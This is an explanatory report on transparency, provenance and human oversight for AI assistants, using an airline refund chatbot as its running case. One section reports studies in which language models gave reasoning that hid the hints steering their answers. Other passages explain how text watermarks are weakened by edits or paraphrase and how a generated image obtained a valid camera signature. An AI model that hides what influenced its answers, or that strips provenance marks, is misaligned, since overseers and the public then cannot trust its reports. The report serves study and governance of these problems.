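A voluntary code of practice explains how to meet the marking and labelling duties. Independent experts drew it up, and the European Commission published it on 10 June 2026 (Munch, 2026, *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*). The code does not cover notices telling customers that they are talking to an AI. If the Commission has assessed a code as adequate, regulators will focus on whether signatories follow it, and may reduce fines for those that do. Companies that don't sign can comply in other ways. The Commission expects these companies to explain their measures, for instance by comparing them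 with those in the code, and warns that they may receive more requests for information.

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act to give older systems four more months to add marks and to postpone the rules for high-risk systems. It entered into force on 27 July.

| Date | What applies from then |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Notices to users, visible labels, and machine-readable marks for systems new to the market |
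| 2 December 2026 | Machine-readable marks for systems that were on the market before 2 August |
| 2 December 2027 | Requirements for AI in listed high-risk uses, such as recruitment |
| 2 August 2028 | Requirements for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |

All of Article 50 was in force by early December 2026. An assistant launched in 2025 had to carry the notice from August but did not need to mark its output until December. Content generated before 2 August needs no mark or label, except that text on a matter of public interest needs a visible label if the company publishes it after that date.

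### Documentation for buyers and regulators

Buyers look to a *model card* for information about how good an assistant is, which a notice to customers does not provide. The card describes what a model is for, how its developer trained and tested it, and where it performs badly. A *system card* does the same for a whole product, including its filters and tools. The distinction matters to the airline because a test of the model does not test the product. Salesforce's article expanding on its five guidelines mentioned model cards only for its predictive AI, which forecasts outcomes.

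An assistant that answers questions about refunds is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so an airline buying one should not rely on the law to require a system card and has to ask for one in the contract. A useful entry in the card might read: "Refund questions, October: 65 of 1,100 sampled answers wrong (5.9%, 95% interval 4.5% to 7.3%). Policy pages as of 1 October. Not tested in Turkish." The airline could act on each part of that entry, whereas "the assistant may make mistakes" would apply to any product on the market.

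Major AI developers now publish less about the models underlying generative AI products. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the latest edition, scores these developers out of 100 by checking whether they disclose 100 specific pieces of information. These cover "upstream" matters such as training data and computing power, the model itself, and "downstream" matters such as how people use it. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Developers disclosed least about training data, the computing power used for training, and what happens after release.

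IBM came first in the 2025 AI transparency index with 95 and Writer second with 72, according to AIgazine's *IBM hits 95 on AI transparency index*. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports that Meta fell from 60 to 31. Part of the fall may be due to a change in method. The 2025 edition was the first to revise the indicators, adding new ones on data acquisition, usage and monitoring, so a developer could have disclosed as much as the year before and still lost points. The 2025 edition also scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time.

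Comparing developers within the same year is more reliable. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* divides the 13 developers by business model. The four that sell to businesses averaged about five times as many upstream points as the seven with mixed customers and the two that sell to consumers. This suggests that business buyers ask for documentation and get it, but the group has only four companies, so an outlier like IBM can account for much of the gap.

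A developer earns the point for publishing a failure rate whether the rate is 1% or 30%, so a high score does not mean that a model is accurate or safe. The Index scores the companies that build models, so it can help the airline choose a supplier that will answer questions, but it does not cover the assistant built on the supplier's model.

### How disclosure affects trust

People tend to trust someone less after learning that the person used AI. Schilke and Reimann (2025), in *The transparency dilemma*, found this in 13 experiments. Trust fell by 16% when students learned that a professor had used AI for grading, by 18% when investors learned that a company had used it in advertising, and by 20% when clients learned that a graphic designer had used it. The fall was smaller among people who liked technology, but it did not disappear. Schilke and Reimann attribute the fall to people seeing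 the use of AI as less legitimate, because it departs from how they think such work ought to be done. Hiding the use of AI is also risky, since trust fell further when somebody else exposed it.

Those experiments mostly concern people who use AI for their own work. A field experiment by Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019), *Machines vs. Humans*, is closer to the airline's case. More than 6,200 customers of a financial company received a sales call from a chatbot or a human. Chatbots that did not identify themselves as chatbots sold as much as experienced staff. When a chatbot identified itself at the start of the call, purchases fell by almost 80%, and customers judged it less knowledgeable and less empathetic. The product and the sales script were the same, so the disclosure caused the drop. The experiment predates ChatGPT, and customers who now use chatbots every day may react less strongly.

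These results give companies a commercial reason to disclose late or quietly, which helps to explain why Article 50 specifies when they must disclose and rules out small print. The results do not show that disclosure is a mistake. The European Commission says the notice is meant to help people avoid overreliance and calibrate their trust, so a fall in trust could be an improvement or a loss. The airline's assistant is more accurate on baggage than on refunds, but a general notice may lower trust in both kinds of answer equally. A sentence beside refund answers, such as "Check the deadline on the linked page before you rely on it", limits the warning to the less accurate answers.

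The airline could test this by showing the general notice to one random group of customers and the specific one to another, then comparing how often each group opens the linked page after right and wrong answers. A good notice increases checking mainly when the answer is wrong. Most surveys measure average trust, which would not reveal this difference.

### Whether disclosure lets buyers reward better products

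Many arguments for transparency rely on the market. If companies disclose how their products behave, buyers will choose the trustworthy ones, and the others will have to improve. The argument needs five premises:

1. Products differ in trustworthiness, and sellers know more about this than buyers do.
2. Sellers can disclose what they know at little cost to themselves.
3. Buyers can understand and compare the disclosures.
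4. Buyers have good reason to believe them.
5. Buyers care enough to pay more or to switch.

If all five hold, even voluntary disclosure should spread. Suppose four vendors sell assistants that give wrong answers 1%, 3%, 5% and 7% of the time, and each percentage point is worth €10,000 a year to a buyer. If no vendor discloses its rate, buyers assume the average, 4%. The best vendor can charge €30,000 more by proving that its rate is 1%. Buyers then assume 5% for the remaining three, so the 3% vendor gains €20,000 by disclosing, and after that the 5% vendor gains €10,000. Only the worst vendor stays silent, so buyers can infer that its rate is the highest. Economists call this process *unravelling*.

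Papakonstantinou and colleagues reject the second and fourth premises. A company that documents its product's limitations gives regulators, plaintiffs and competitors "a roadmap of its weaknesses", and a risk that it recorded but did not fix can do it more damage than one it never acknowledged. A competitor that discloses nothing avoids these risks. In the example, if disclosure costs a vendor €25,000 in legal and competitive risk, the 1% vendor still discloses but the 3% vendor does not, and unravelling stops there. At €35,000, no vendor would want to disclose first.

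The objection that buyers may not believe vendors' claims is more damaging. If nobody checks the published rates, the vendor with a 7% rate can claim 1% as easily as the best vendor can. Buyers then discount all such claims, and the honest vendor can't charge more for its better product. Papakonstantinou and colleagues compare this with the economist George Akerlof's "market for lemons", in which buyers who can't tell good used cars from bad ones won't pay the price of a good one.

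They also cite a 2026 survey of 56 venture-capital practitioners, which bears on the third premise. Of these, 73% agreed that companies with stronger responsible AI practices are likely to do better financially, but only 27% had in-house expertise on the subject and 14% rated their own ability to assess the risks as good. The sample is small and covers investors rather than customers, but an airline's purchasing department is unlikely to be better prepared.

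Their conclusion, that the market needs independent certification, does not follow for every kind of disclosure. The airline can check some claims itself, such as how often the assistant declines questions that the policy pages don't cover. It can't check a claim about how the developer filtered its training data, so it needs a third party or has to take the vendor's word. A record of faults found and repaired can also reduce a company's legal risk, by helping it show the reasonable care that the tribunal found missing at Air Canada. The record increases that risk when it lists faults that the company knew about and didn't fix.

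Mandatory disclosure would answer the complaint about cost, because competitors that now disclose nothing would have to bear it too. Article 50 does not mandate this kind of disclosure. It requires every chatbot in the European Union to carry much the same notice, which cannot help a buyer tell a good chatbot from a bad one. The Transparency Index results fit the sceptical view better than the market argument. Stanford HAI concludes that scores depend mainly on how much each company prioritises transparency, rather than on industry-wide incentives. If buyers consistently rewarded disclosure, more companies would have had reason to follow IBM.

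### Why a model's reasoning may not explain its answer

A customer whose flight moved by five hours needs a justification she can check, such as "Your flight moved by five hours. Our rules give a full refund for changes of more than three hours", with a link to the rules page and the page's date. This explanation is good if the rule and the facts are right, whatever happened inside the model. An engineer who wants to prevent another wrong answer needs a true account of what caused the last one.

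Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text sometimes shows at least part of what caused the answer, because the model may need the written steps to solve a hard problem. But the model produces the reasoning in the same way as any other text, by choosing plausible words one after another, and the text does not show the calculations that select those words. Training that rewards correct answers, or explanations that readers find convincing, does not by itself reward accurate explanations of what caused the answer. Some products also show users only a summary of the reasoning, which can leave out more information.

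In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) added cues to prompts to test whether models' explanations disclose what influenced their answers. In some tests, the correct option in every example question was "(A)". In others, the prompt mentioned which answer the user favoured. Both cues made the models more likely to choose the suggested answer, and when the user favoured a wrong one, accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a set of 13 reasoning tasks. The models' explanations justified the wrong answers with arguments about the question and almost never mentioned the cue.

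Models trained to reason at length did better but still performed poorly. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic added hints about the answer to questions and examined cases where the hint changed the model's choice. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. Newer models have replaced both, so the percentages are out of date. The method still works for any model because the researchers know what changed the answer without relying on the model's explanation.

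The airline can use the same idea. Suppose the assistant grants refunds in 100 test conversations about five-hour changes, each time citing the three-hour rule. Staff raise the limit to six hours in a test copy and repeat the questions. If 92 answers switch to a refusal and eight still grant the refund, the rule probably did not decide those eight. Staff should also repeat the questions with the original limit, since some answers vary by chance.

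Written reasoning is least useful for detecting an influence that nobody would admit to. If the assistant mentions cash refunds less often to customers with minority names, its reasoning will probably cite the refund policy each time and never mention the name. A reviewer could find each explanation sensible, but the test with paired names would reveal the difference.

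## Provenance of data and of generated content

Provenance is the recorded origin and history of something. Three things in the airline's product need such a record. The *training data* is the text the model learned from, most of which the developer collected before the airline became a customer. The *retrieved documents* are the airline's policy pages. The *generated content* is anything the product makes, such as a chat reply or a picture for an advertisement. The airline can keep complete records for its own pages, but for training data it depends on what the developer discloses.

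### What a record of origin leaves open

A record of origin does not settle questions of consent, legality or truth. Suppose the software vendor fine-tuned the assistant (trained its model further) on 40,000 old chats between the airline's customers and staff.

- *Provenance.* The chats date from 2022 to 2024 and come from the airline's call centre, and a contractor removed the names.
- *Consent.* The customers may have agreed to this use, or nobody may have asked them.
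- *Legality.* The use may be lawful without consent, or unlawful for some other reason, such as a breach of contract.
- *Truth.* In some of the chats, staff may have quoted the wrong refund deadline.

A photograph with a verified origin can still be used to support a false claim. For example, a passenger might claim compensation for a broken suitcase and send a photo that her camera has digitally signed. The signature, date and camera model are all correct, but the claim is false because the suitcase broke in the taxi home. Labels on AI-generated images have a similar limit. As *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) points out, they can show how an image came about but not why.

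A valid signature can also accompany a false record. In September 2025, the photographer Adam Horshack generated a picture of a pug flying an aeroplane and encoded it in Nikon's file format. He then used the multiple-exposure mode of a Nikon Z6 III to get the image signed, and it passed validation, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025). The signature showed that a Nikon camera had signed the file, but not that the camera had photographed the scene.

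### Lineage records for training data

A lineage record describes where a dataset came from, what people did to it and which models were trained on it. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) separates information about the dataset from information about its supply chain, which includes consent, licences, vendors, contracts and the people who labelled the data. A record for the 40,000 chats might look like this.

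| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Source | The airline's call-centre system |
| Collection | January 2022 to December 2024, saved automatically |
| Consent | Privacy notice of 2021, which does not mention AI training |
| Licence | Contract between airline and vendor, for this product only |
| Processing | Names and booking codes removed; 12,000 duplicates deleted |
| Workers | A contractor's staff rated each reply; paid by the hour |
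| Use | Fine-tuning of the assistant released in May 2026 |

The airline would learn from the consent entry about a problem that the other entries do not show. The vendor can use the last entry to find the affected product if someone discovers wrong deadlines in the chats.

An outsider can check very little about the provenance of training data by questioning the model. Shen and colleagues note that a model can learn from a text without repeating it, and that its answers cannot show whether people consented to the use of their data. Checking requires access to the data. The most limited form of access is a search that shows only whether a particular book or web page is in the dataset. A developer could also show a sample or open the whole dataset, but commercial developers usually keep their data secret.

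Records were poor even for public datasets. The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers who began auditing such datasets in 2023, traced more than 1,800 of them and found that popular hosting sites omitted the licence for over 70% and often gave the wrong one for the rest. Disclosure was voluntary at the time, but Europe and California have since passed laws that require it.

### The European template and California's AB 2013

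The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) provides the template they must use, which it describes as a "common minimal baseline". The first section identifies the developer, the model and the broad types of data. The second lists the sources under six headings: public datasets, private datasets, material scraped from the web, user data, synthetic data and other sources. The third covers data processing, including how the developer respected limits on text and data mining and removed illegal content. The duty applies from 2 August 2025 and is enforceable from a year later. Models on the market before the duty began have until August 2027 to comply.

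California's Assembly Bill 2013 has applied since 1 January 2026 and covers generative systems released since 2022. The full text, in AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)*, lists twelve items that developers must include in a "high-level summary" of their training data. These include the sources or owners of the datasets, their approximate size, when the developer collected the data, and whether they contain copyrighted material or personal information. Developers must also disclose whether they bought or licensed the data, but the list does not mention consent.

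The Californian law also counts anyone who substantially modifies a system for public use as a developer, and this includes fine-tuning that materially changes performance. The vendor that trained the assistant on 40,000 chats may therefore have to publish its own summary if Californians can use the assistant. The airline should ask for that summary, because the original developer's would not cover those chats.

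Neither law gives individuals a way to look up their own work. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that an illustrator who wants to know whether a model was trained on her drawings may find a dataset's name and collection period, but that AB 2013 does not expressly require a searchable list of works. Shen and colleagues attribute some of this vagueness to lobbying, during which "a description" of the data became "a high-level summary".

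xAI, which develops the chatbot Grok, argues that even a partial list of sources would help its rivals, and that the law violates its rights to free speech and property. California replies that the summaries are factual product information and that xAI has not identified a specific trade secret it would have to reveal. A federal judge refused to suspend the law in March 2026. An appeals court heard xAI's challenge to that refusal on 18 November but had not published a decision ten days later, so the duty still applied.

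### How fully developers comply

Large developers were slow to follow the European rule. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) reports that a search in January 2026 found no summaries from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI or xAI, although some of them had released new models since the duty began. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* reports that OpenAI, Google and Mistral had published short descriptions of training data with new models, but with far less detail than the template requires.

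Blankvoort and colleagues found four summaries from smaller developers and a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4 model. They scored all five on up to 242 points, such as whether a field was complete and easy to understand. Apertus, a Swiss public model, did best, with 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness. Phi-4 scored 33% and 25%, although it was unclear whether Microsoft intended its document as the official summary. Where the template asks about the use of public data, Microsoft answered with a claim about legality rather than provenance: "Microsoft follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information". The scores measure how well developers completed the form, so a developer could score 100% with a false account of its data.

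More summaries appeared around the start of enforcement in August 2026. AI Accountability Lab, where Blankvoort and Pandit work, gives the count at that point in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*. Its *GPAI Training Transparency* now lists 80 summaries and 46 models without one. Quality still varies. Google covers whole model families in a single document, even where the models' training differed significantly, while Anthropic and Mistral publish separate summaries that often show important differences within a family. An airline that uses one model can learn more from a separate summary.

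Compliance in California also varies. Shen and colleagues found that OpenAI had posted a short document with broad categories, and Google one brief statement for all its generative services, from advertising to Gemini. Anthropic gave the most detail and tried to cover every item on the list. The researchers judged that none of the three disclosures was specific enough to protect anyone's personal data or copyright.

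Buyers can ask for more precise information about training data than either law requires. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026) grades vendors' answers to public-sector buyers on a three-point scale. A seller of object-detection software received the lowest grade for stating that its data were "collected and trained legally and exceeding industry best-practice standards". A seller of a writing tool received the highest for explaining that it trains on a random sample of texts from free, non-business accounts after removing identifying details. The airline could ask its vendor which customers' conversations it trains on, from which dates, and whether the airline's own are among them.

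### Records for the documents behind an answer

The airline can keep records for its own policy pages without anyone's permission. In the earlier example, the refund page still listed a 60-day limit for applications after the limit had dropped to 30 days. Suppose the change took effect on 1 October 2026 and the page had this record.

| Field | Entry | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Head of refunds | Someone has to answer for the page |
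| Version | 7 | Staff can find every answer that used this wording |
| Based on | Conditions of carriage, version 11 | A program can detect that version 12 is now in force |
| Dates | Valid from 1 March 2026; review by 1 September 2026 | The search tool can skip the page once its review is overdue |
| Copied to the search index | 12 October 2026 | Staff can tell whether the index is behind the website |
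| Access rights | Public | The search tool can keep staff-only pages away from customers |

The airline would have noticed the error from the "based on" field, because the conditions of carriage were already at version 12, or from the overdue review. Some of the other fields would not have exposed it. Nobody had edited the page, so version 7 of the page was still the latest, and the search index held a fresh copy. Many document systems record only when someone last saved a file, which would not have revealed the error either.

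The record also helps the airline correct a mistake. If 5,000 customers a month ask about refunds after schedule changes and the airline discovers the error on 14 October, about 2,300 of them may already have received the wrong deadline. Staff can use the page versions in the logs to find those customers and write to them before their 30 days run out.

The search tool needs to apply access rights before it searches, so that it skips any page the customer has no right to read. For example, an internal page might tell staff to offer a voucher worth up to €150 when a customer threatens to complain. If the tool passes this page to the model with an instruction to keep it secret, a customer may still get the model to reveal it.

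### A signed content credential, step by step

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, publishes an open standard for attaching a signed record of origin to pictures, video and other media. The first consumer camera to support it was a Leica in October 2023, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), and Adobe's software and several image generators now attach these records. The airline's generated picture of a roomy cabin would go through the following steps.

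1. The image generator makes the picture and writes a *manifest*, a set of statements about it, such as "a generative AI tool made this image" and the time.
2. The generator calculates a *hash*, a short code that changes if the file's contents change, and stores it in the manifest. The calculation leaves out certain parts of the file, known as the exclusion range.
3. The generator signs the manifest with a secret key. A certificate from a recognised authority links the key to the company that holds it.
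4. A designer at the airline crops the picture. The editing program adds a new signed manifest that records the crop and refers back to the earlier one.
5. A viewer's software recalculates the hash and checks the signature. It should also check that a trusted authority issued the certificate and has not revoked it.
6. The software shows the viewer who signed the picture and what they stated about it.

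If every check succeeds, the viewer knows that the holder of a certain key made these statements about this file. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026), a critique of the standard, finds that the standard makes only two security claims: software can detect tampering with the credential, and it can detect changes to the file outside the exclusion range. It argues that this protection should cover the whole file. It also notes that the standard's designers did not intend it to determine authenticity, although some of its promoters have implied that it does.

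The Nikon case also revealed a weakness in step 5, which is that revoking a certificate protects viewers only if their software checks for revocation. Nikon paused its signing service and said it would revoke every certificate it had issued, according to Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed*. But heise online's *Photo news* reports that other checking sites continued to accept the falsified images.

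The manifest is also easy to lose, because screenshots, re-encoding and most uploads produce a new file without one. A picture with no credential may therefore be a genuine photograph, a generated image that somebody copied, or the output of a tool that never adds credentials. The airline should not treat a missing credential as evidence that a customer's photo is fake.

### A statistical watermark in text

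When someone copies text out of a chat window, any attached provenance record is left behind. A text watermark stays with the text because it is encoded in the choice of words.

The simplest scheme, which researchers at the University of Maryland proposed in 2023, works on one word at a time (strictly, one *token*, which can be part of a word). Before the model chooses a word, a program uses a secret key and the previous word to divide the vocabulary at random into two halves. It then slightly raises the probability of every word in the favoured half. The division changes with each word, so a reader sees no pattern. A writer who does not know the key will use favoured words about half the time. A detector with the key repeats the divisions, counts the favoured words and calculates

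z = (g − γn) / √(nγ(1 − γ)),

where *n* is the number of words, *g* is the number of favoured ones and *γ* is the share of the vocabulary that the scheme favours. The top of the fraction is the excess over the number expected by chance. The bottom is the standard deviation, or the typical size of a chance difference. For 130 favoured words out of 200, with a favoured share of one half,

z = (130 − 100) / √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 30 / 7.07 ≈ 4.2.

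About one in 75,000 unmarked texts would contain at least 130 favoured words, so a detector that used this threshold to check 200,000 unmarked texts would wrongly flag about three.

Short texts give much weaker evidence. In a 50-word reply with the same 65% share of favoured words, z falls to about 2.1, and a threshold that low would produce about 3,400 false alarms in 200,000 unmarked texts. Editing also weakens the mark. If an employee replaces 40 scattered words in the 200-word reply, the share of favoured words falls back to 50% at up to 80 positions, because each new word also changes which words are favoured at the next position. If all 80 are affected, the expected count of favoured words falls to 0.65 × 120 + 0.5 × 80 = 118, and z to about 2.5. A thorough paraphrase or a translation can remove the mark altogether.

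The scheme also depends on words the model could have chosen differently. If the policy's wording is "30 days", an accurate assistant can't replace "30" with a favoured number. Replies that follow the policy pages closely therefore tend to carry a weaker mark than a poem of the same length.

Google's SynthID uses a tournament to watermark text, and other methods for images, audio and video. The model draws several candidates for the next word using its usual probabilities. A secret key and the preceding words give each candidate a set of random-looking scores, one for each round. In each round, candidates are paired and the one with the higher score advances. The final winner goes into the text. A detector with the key recalculates the scores and checks whether their average is higher than chance would produce. The tournament can be set up to leave each word's probability unchanged when averaged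 over all possible keys, whereas the simpler scheme always makes favoured words more likely. Google tested this version of the tournament on about 20 million Gemini replies and found no meaningful difference in users' ratings. Like the simpler scheme, it works less well on text that is short, heavily edited or tightly constrained.

The airline would learn little about its own replies from either scheme. If the developer uses the same key for all its customers, a mark shows that the developer's model probably wrote the text, but not which company's assistant sent it. If an airline customer produces a screenshot in which the assistant promises 60 days, the airline's log is better evidence.

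Only someone with the key can detect these marks, so the public depends on the companies' own detection tools. Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools* describes a test of such tools in August 2026. Seven providers appeared to have no public detector. Among the rest, only one provider's detector recognised all the images from its own generator.

### What happens to the marks on social media

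European law requires machine-readable marks on generated content, but most people will see a warning only if a platform reads the mark and displays a label. In October 2025 Indicator, a publication about online deception, reported that five platforms had correctly labelled 169 of 516 AI-generated posts, or 33%. Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* describes another audit, run in March 2026 with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI. Six months later, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) made 17 realistic images and videos with ten tools for *Drowning in AI Slop*, posted them on up to four platforms and checked for labels after 24 hours.

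| Platform | Labelled, Indicator, March 2026 | Labelled, Rijsbosch and colleagues, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 15 of 105 images (14%) | 14 of 17 (82%) |
| YouTube | About half | 5 of 8 (63%) |
| TikTok | About a third | 10 of 17 (59%) |
| X | Not tested | 7 of 17 (41%) |
| LinkedIn and Pinterest | 67% each | Not tested |

Instagram appears to have improved most, although the two audits used different sets of tools. In September it labelled all five files from Google, Meta and OpenAI. Rijsbosch and colleagues made few uploads and used one account per platform, so the differences between platforms are uncertain. The failures to label are still informative, because 15 of the 17 files carried marks that free tools could detect. OpenAI's files had several kinds of mark, including a C2PA manifest, but neither TikTok nor YouTube labelled them.

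Rijsbosch and colleagues also downloaded their posts to see what remained of the marks. The platforms had removed most of them, but Google's and OpenAI's verification tools could still recognise their own companies' content. This is a good reason to use both methods, since a watermark in the image can survive an upload that strips the manifest. Only TikTok consistently added its own machine-readable mark to files it had labelled, which helps the next platform if somebody reposts them.

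Labels are less common on the posts where they matter most. Rijsbosch and colleagues searched the four platforms for terms such as "war", "flood" and "trump", and examined a random sample of 400 of the resulting posts by hand. They identified 43 deepfakes, 14 of which (33%) had a platform label. With so few cases, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 20% to 47%. The reviewers counted only posts with clear signs of generation, so they may have missed the most convincing fakes. Some labels are also hard to find. On Instagram, 40% of the AI labels in the wider collection of posts appeared only in the post's description.

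The airline therefore can't rely on the mark in its cabin picture to inform anyone. It should put a visible label in the image, switch on the platform's own AI label when it posts the advertisement, and keep the signed original. A platform may also wrongly put an AI label on a genuine photograph of the cabin. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a review of 40 platforms' policies as they stood in mid-2025, found that 13 label content automatically but only two, Pinterest and Vimeo, let people appeal incorrect labels.

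## Human oversight

Human oversight means that a person can notice, correct or stop what an AI product does. Vendors often answer doubts about a product by pointing out that a person checks its work. Oversight takes three main forms, which differ in when the person steps in.

Under *approval before each action*, the product acts only after a person consents. The airline's assistant could draft refund replies for staff to send. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes two versions of this in Amazon's platform for agents, which are programs that act on their own to carry out tasks. A user can confirm a proposed action, or take back control to change the details before it runs. Approval could in principle prevent every error, but a person has to review every action.

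Under *monitoring with power to intervene*, the product acts on its own while a supervisor watches. At the airline, a team leader might follow live chats on a dashboard, take over one that is going badly, and switch the assistant off if many chats go badly. This needs fewer people, but a wrong reply takes only seconds to send, so the team leader will often be too late to stop it from reaching the first customer.

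*Review after the event* means reading samples of the logs. It suits mistakes that the airline can undo. If staff find a wrong refund deadline within days, they can still write to the customers who received it, but the airline may never recover a payment sent to the wrong account.

### What an overseer needs

All three forms of oversight depend on the overseer's working conditions. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use, and Article 26 requires deployers to assign suitable people to the task. Article 14 also expects overseers to remain aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough.

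| What an overseer needs | At the airline | What the Act requires for high-risk systems |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant information | The draft, the booking and the policy now in force | A design that lets overseers understand the system's limits, spot anomalies and interpret its output |
| Competence | Enough knowledge of the refund rules to answer without the draft | Competence and training |
| Time | Enough minutes per draft to check the policy | Not mentioned |
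| Authority | Permission to change any draft and to stop the assistant | Power to disregard, override or reverse an output, and to stop the system |
| No penalty for disagreeing | Speed targets that allow for rejected drafts | Not mentioned |

Deployers must also give overseers the "necessary support", which a regulator could read as including time. But the Act requires only that people be *able* to oversee a system and doesn't specify what share of errors they must catch. Since the refund assistant isn't a high-risk use, the two articles serve the airline only as a useful but incomplete checklist.

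### "A person checks it, so it is safe"

Human review corrects an error only if the reviewer has the information to detect it, recognises it as an error, and can act on it. Any of these steps can fail, so the overall correction rate is the product of their success rates. If reviewers have the information to detect 90% of errors, recognise 75% of those, and correct 90% of the ones they recognise, they remove 0.90 × 0.75 × 0.90, or about 61%, of all errors.

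The first premise fails when reviewers can't see the error on the screen. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents that work on users' files, and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 31, the approval prompt showed a command but not what the command would do to the files. Approving "python3 setup.py" means approving whatever code that script contains. The airline's reviewers would have the same problem if they saw only the draft and the passage it came from. When the refund page still gives the old 60-day limit, the draft matches its source, and a careful reviewer will approve it. Reviewers also need access to the conditions of carriage.

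Omissions are especially hard to spot. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in healthcare, notes that finding one means recognising what is absent, whereas other errors are visible in the text.

In a warning letter dated 2 April 2026 (*Purolea Cosmetics Lab*), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) told a Michigan maker of homeopathic drugs that it had broken manufacturing rules by failing to review documents that AI agents had written for it, including drug specifications, procedures and production records. The company had also sold drugs without first validating its manufacturing process (showing that the process reliably yields a product that meets its specification). When inspectors raised this, the company replied that it hadn't known about the requirement because its AI agent had never mentioned it. Someone who didn't know about the requirement could have read every AI-written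 document closely without noticing that it was missing.

If Purolea resumes production with AI's help, an authorised member of its quality unit must review and clear whatever the AI produces. This review will only work if that person knows the rules. FDA separately advised the company to hire a qualified consultant. FDA's warning letter does not show that AI made the drugs unsafe, since inspectors also found insects and filth in the building, and batches that nobody had tested for microbes. NutraIngredients' *FDA warning letter surrounding herpes products underscores potential misuse of AI* (2026) counts the letter as the fourth from FDA to mention AI.

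### How often reviewers recognise errors

The study closest to the airline's case is by Biro and colleagues (2025). In it, 20 primary care doctors handled 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply, and four of the drafts contained errors. According to PcMed Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, the doctors missed two thirds of the faulty drafts on average, and only one doctor addressed all four. The medical reference service epocrates reports that between 35% and 45% of the faulty drafts were sent unedited. Yet 90% of the doctors called the drafts trustworthy. The sample is small and the messages were simulated, but the doctors were experts doing a familiar task.

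A randomised trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested whether training protects people from automation bias. Forty-four doctors in Pakistan, all with 20 hours of instruction in using AI critically, diagnosed six written cases. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the others. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7).

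That difference probably overstates automation bias. The comparison group had correct advice, so a doctor who ignored every bad recommendation would still have lacked the help the other group received. A third group without any AI would have separated the harm of bad advice from the benefit of good advice.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) avoids this problem by recording what people thought before they saw the advice. Pathology experts judged whether the proportion of tumour cells in a sample was above or below 25%, first alone and then with AI. In 560 assessments, they changed their answer to match the AI's 67 times, and 29 of these changes were right and 38 wrong. The paper puts the rate of automation bias at about 7% (38 of 560). However, the 560 include cases where the advice was right, so the share of bad advice that misled someone must be higher. Time pressure did not change the rate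 but seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

The evidence is less uniform than these three studies suggest. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and none in four. Those four, and the studies with the weakest effects, tested experts on tasks from their own jobs, while many of the others used online workers with no stake in the answer. Experience seems to help, though even experts can lose much of their accuracy. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an older mammogram experiment in which wrong suggestions that supposedly came from an AI reduced accuracy from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

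*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* also provides evidence from real clinics. A classifier could barely tell the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors who didn't, which suggests that the doctors weren't simply copying its assessments. But this comparison doesn't measure how many of the chatbot's errors the doctors caught.

Human review can work very well under the right conditions. *For the record* cites a fall in clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8% after people reviewed notes made by speech recognition. Errors were common, so reviewers had good reason to look for them, and garbled speech is often easy to recognise. Errors in fluent generated text can be harder to spot, because a refund reply with the wrong deadline reads as smoothly as a correct one.

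Warnings can direct a reviewer's attention to doubtful cases. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested this with 72 AI-trained doctors and six cases, again with errors in three of the AI's recommendations. Half the doctors saw ChatGPT's general benchmark accuracy, plus a traffic light for each case based on ratings from three other language models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the rest (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). The airline could copy the traffic light, but it would need to know how often wrong drafts get a green light, because reviewers will probably check drafts marked green the least.

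### Whether reviewers can act on what they notice

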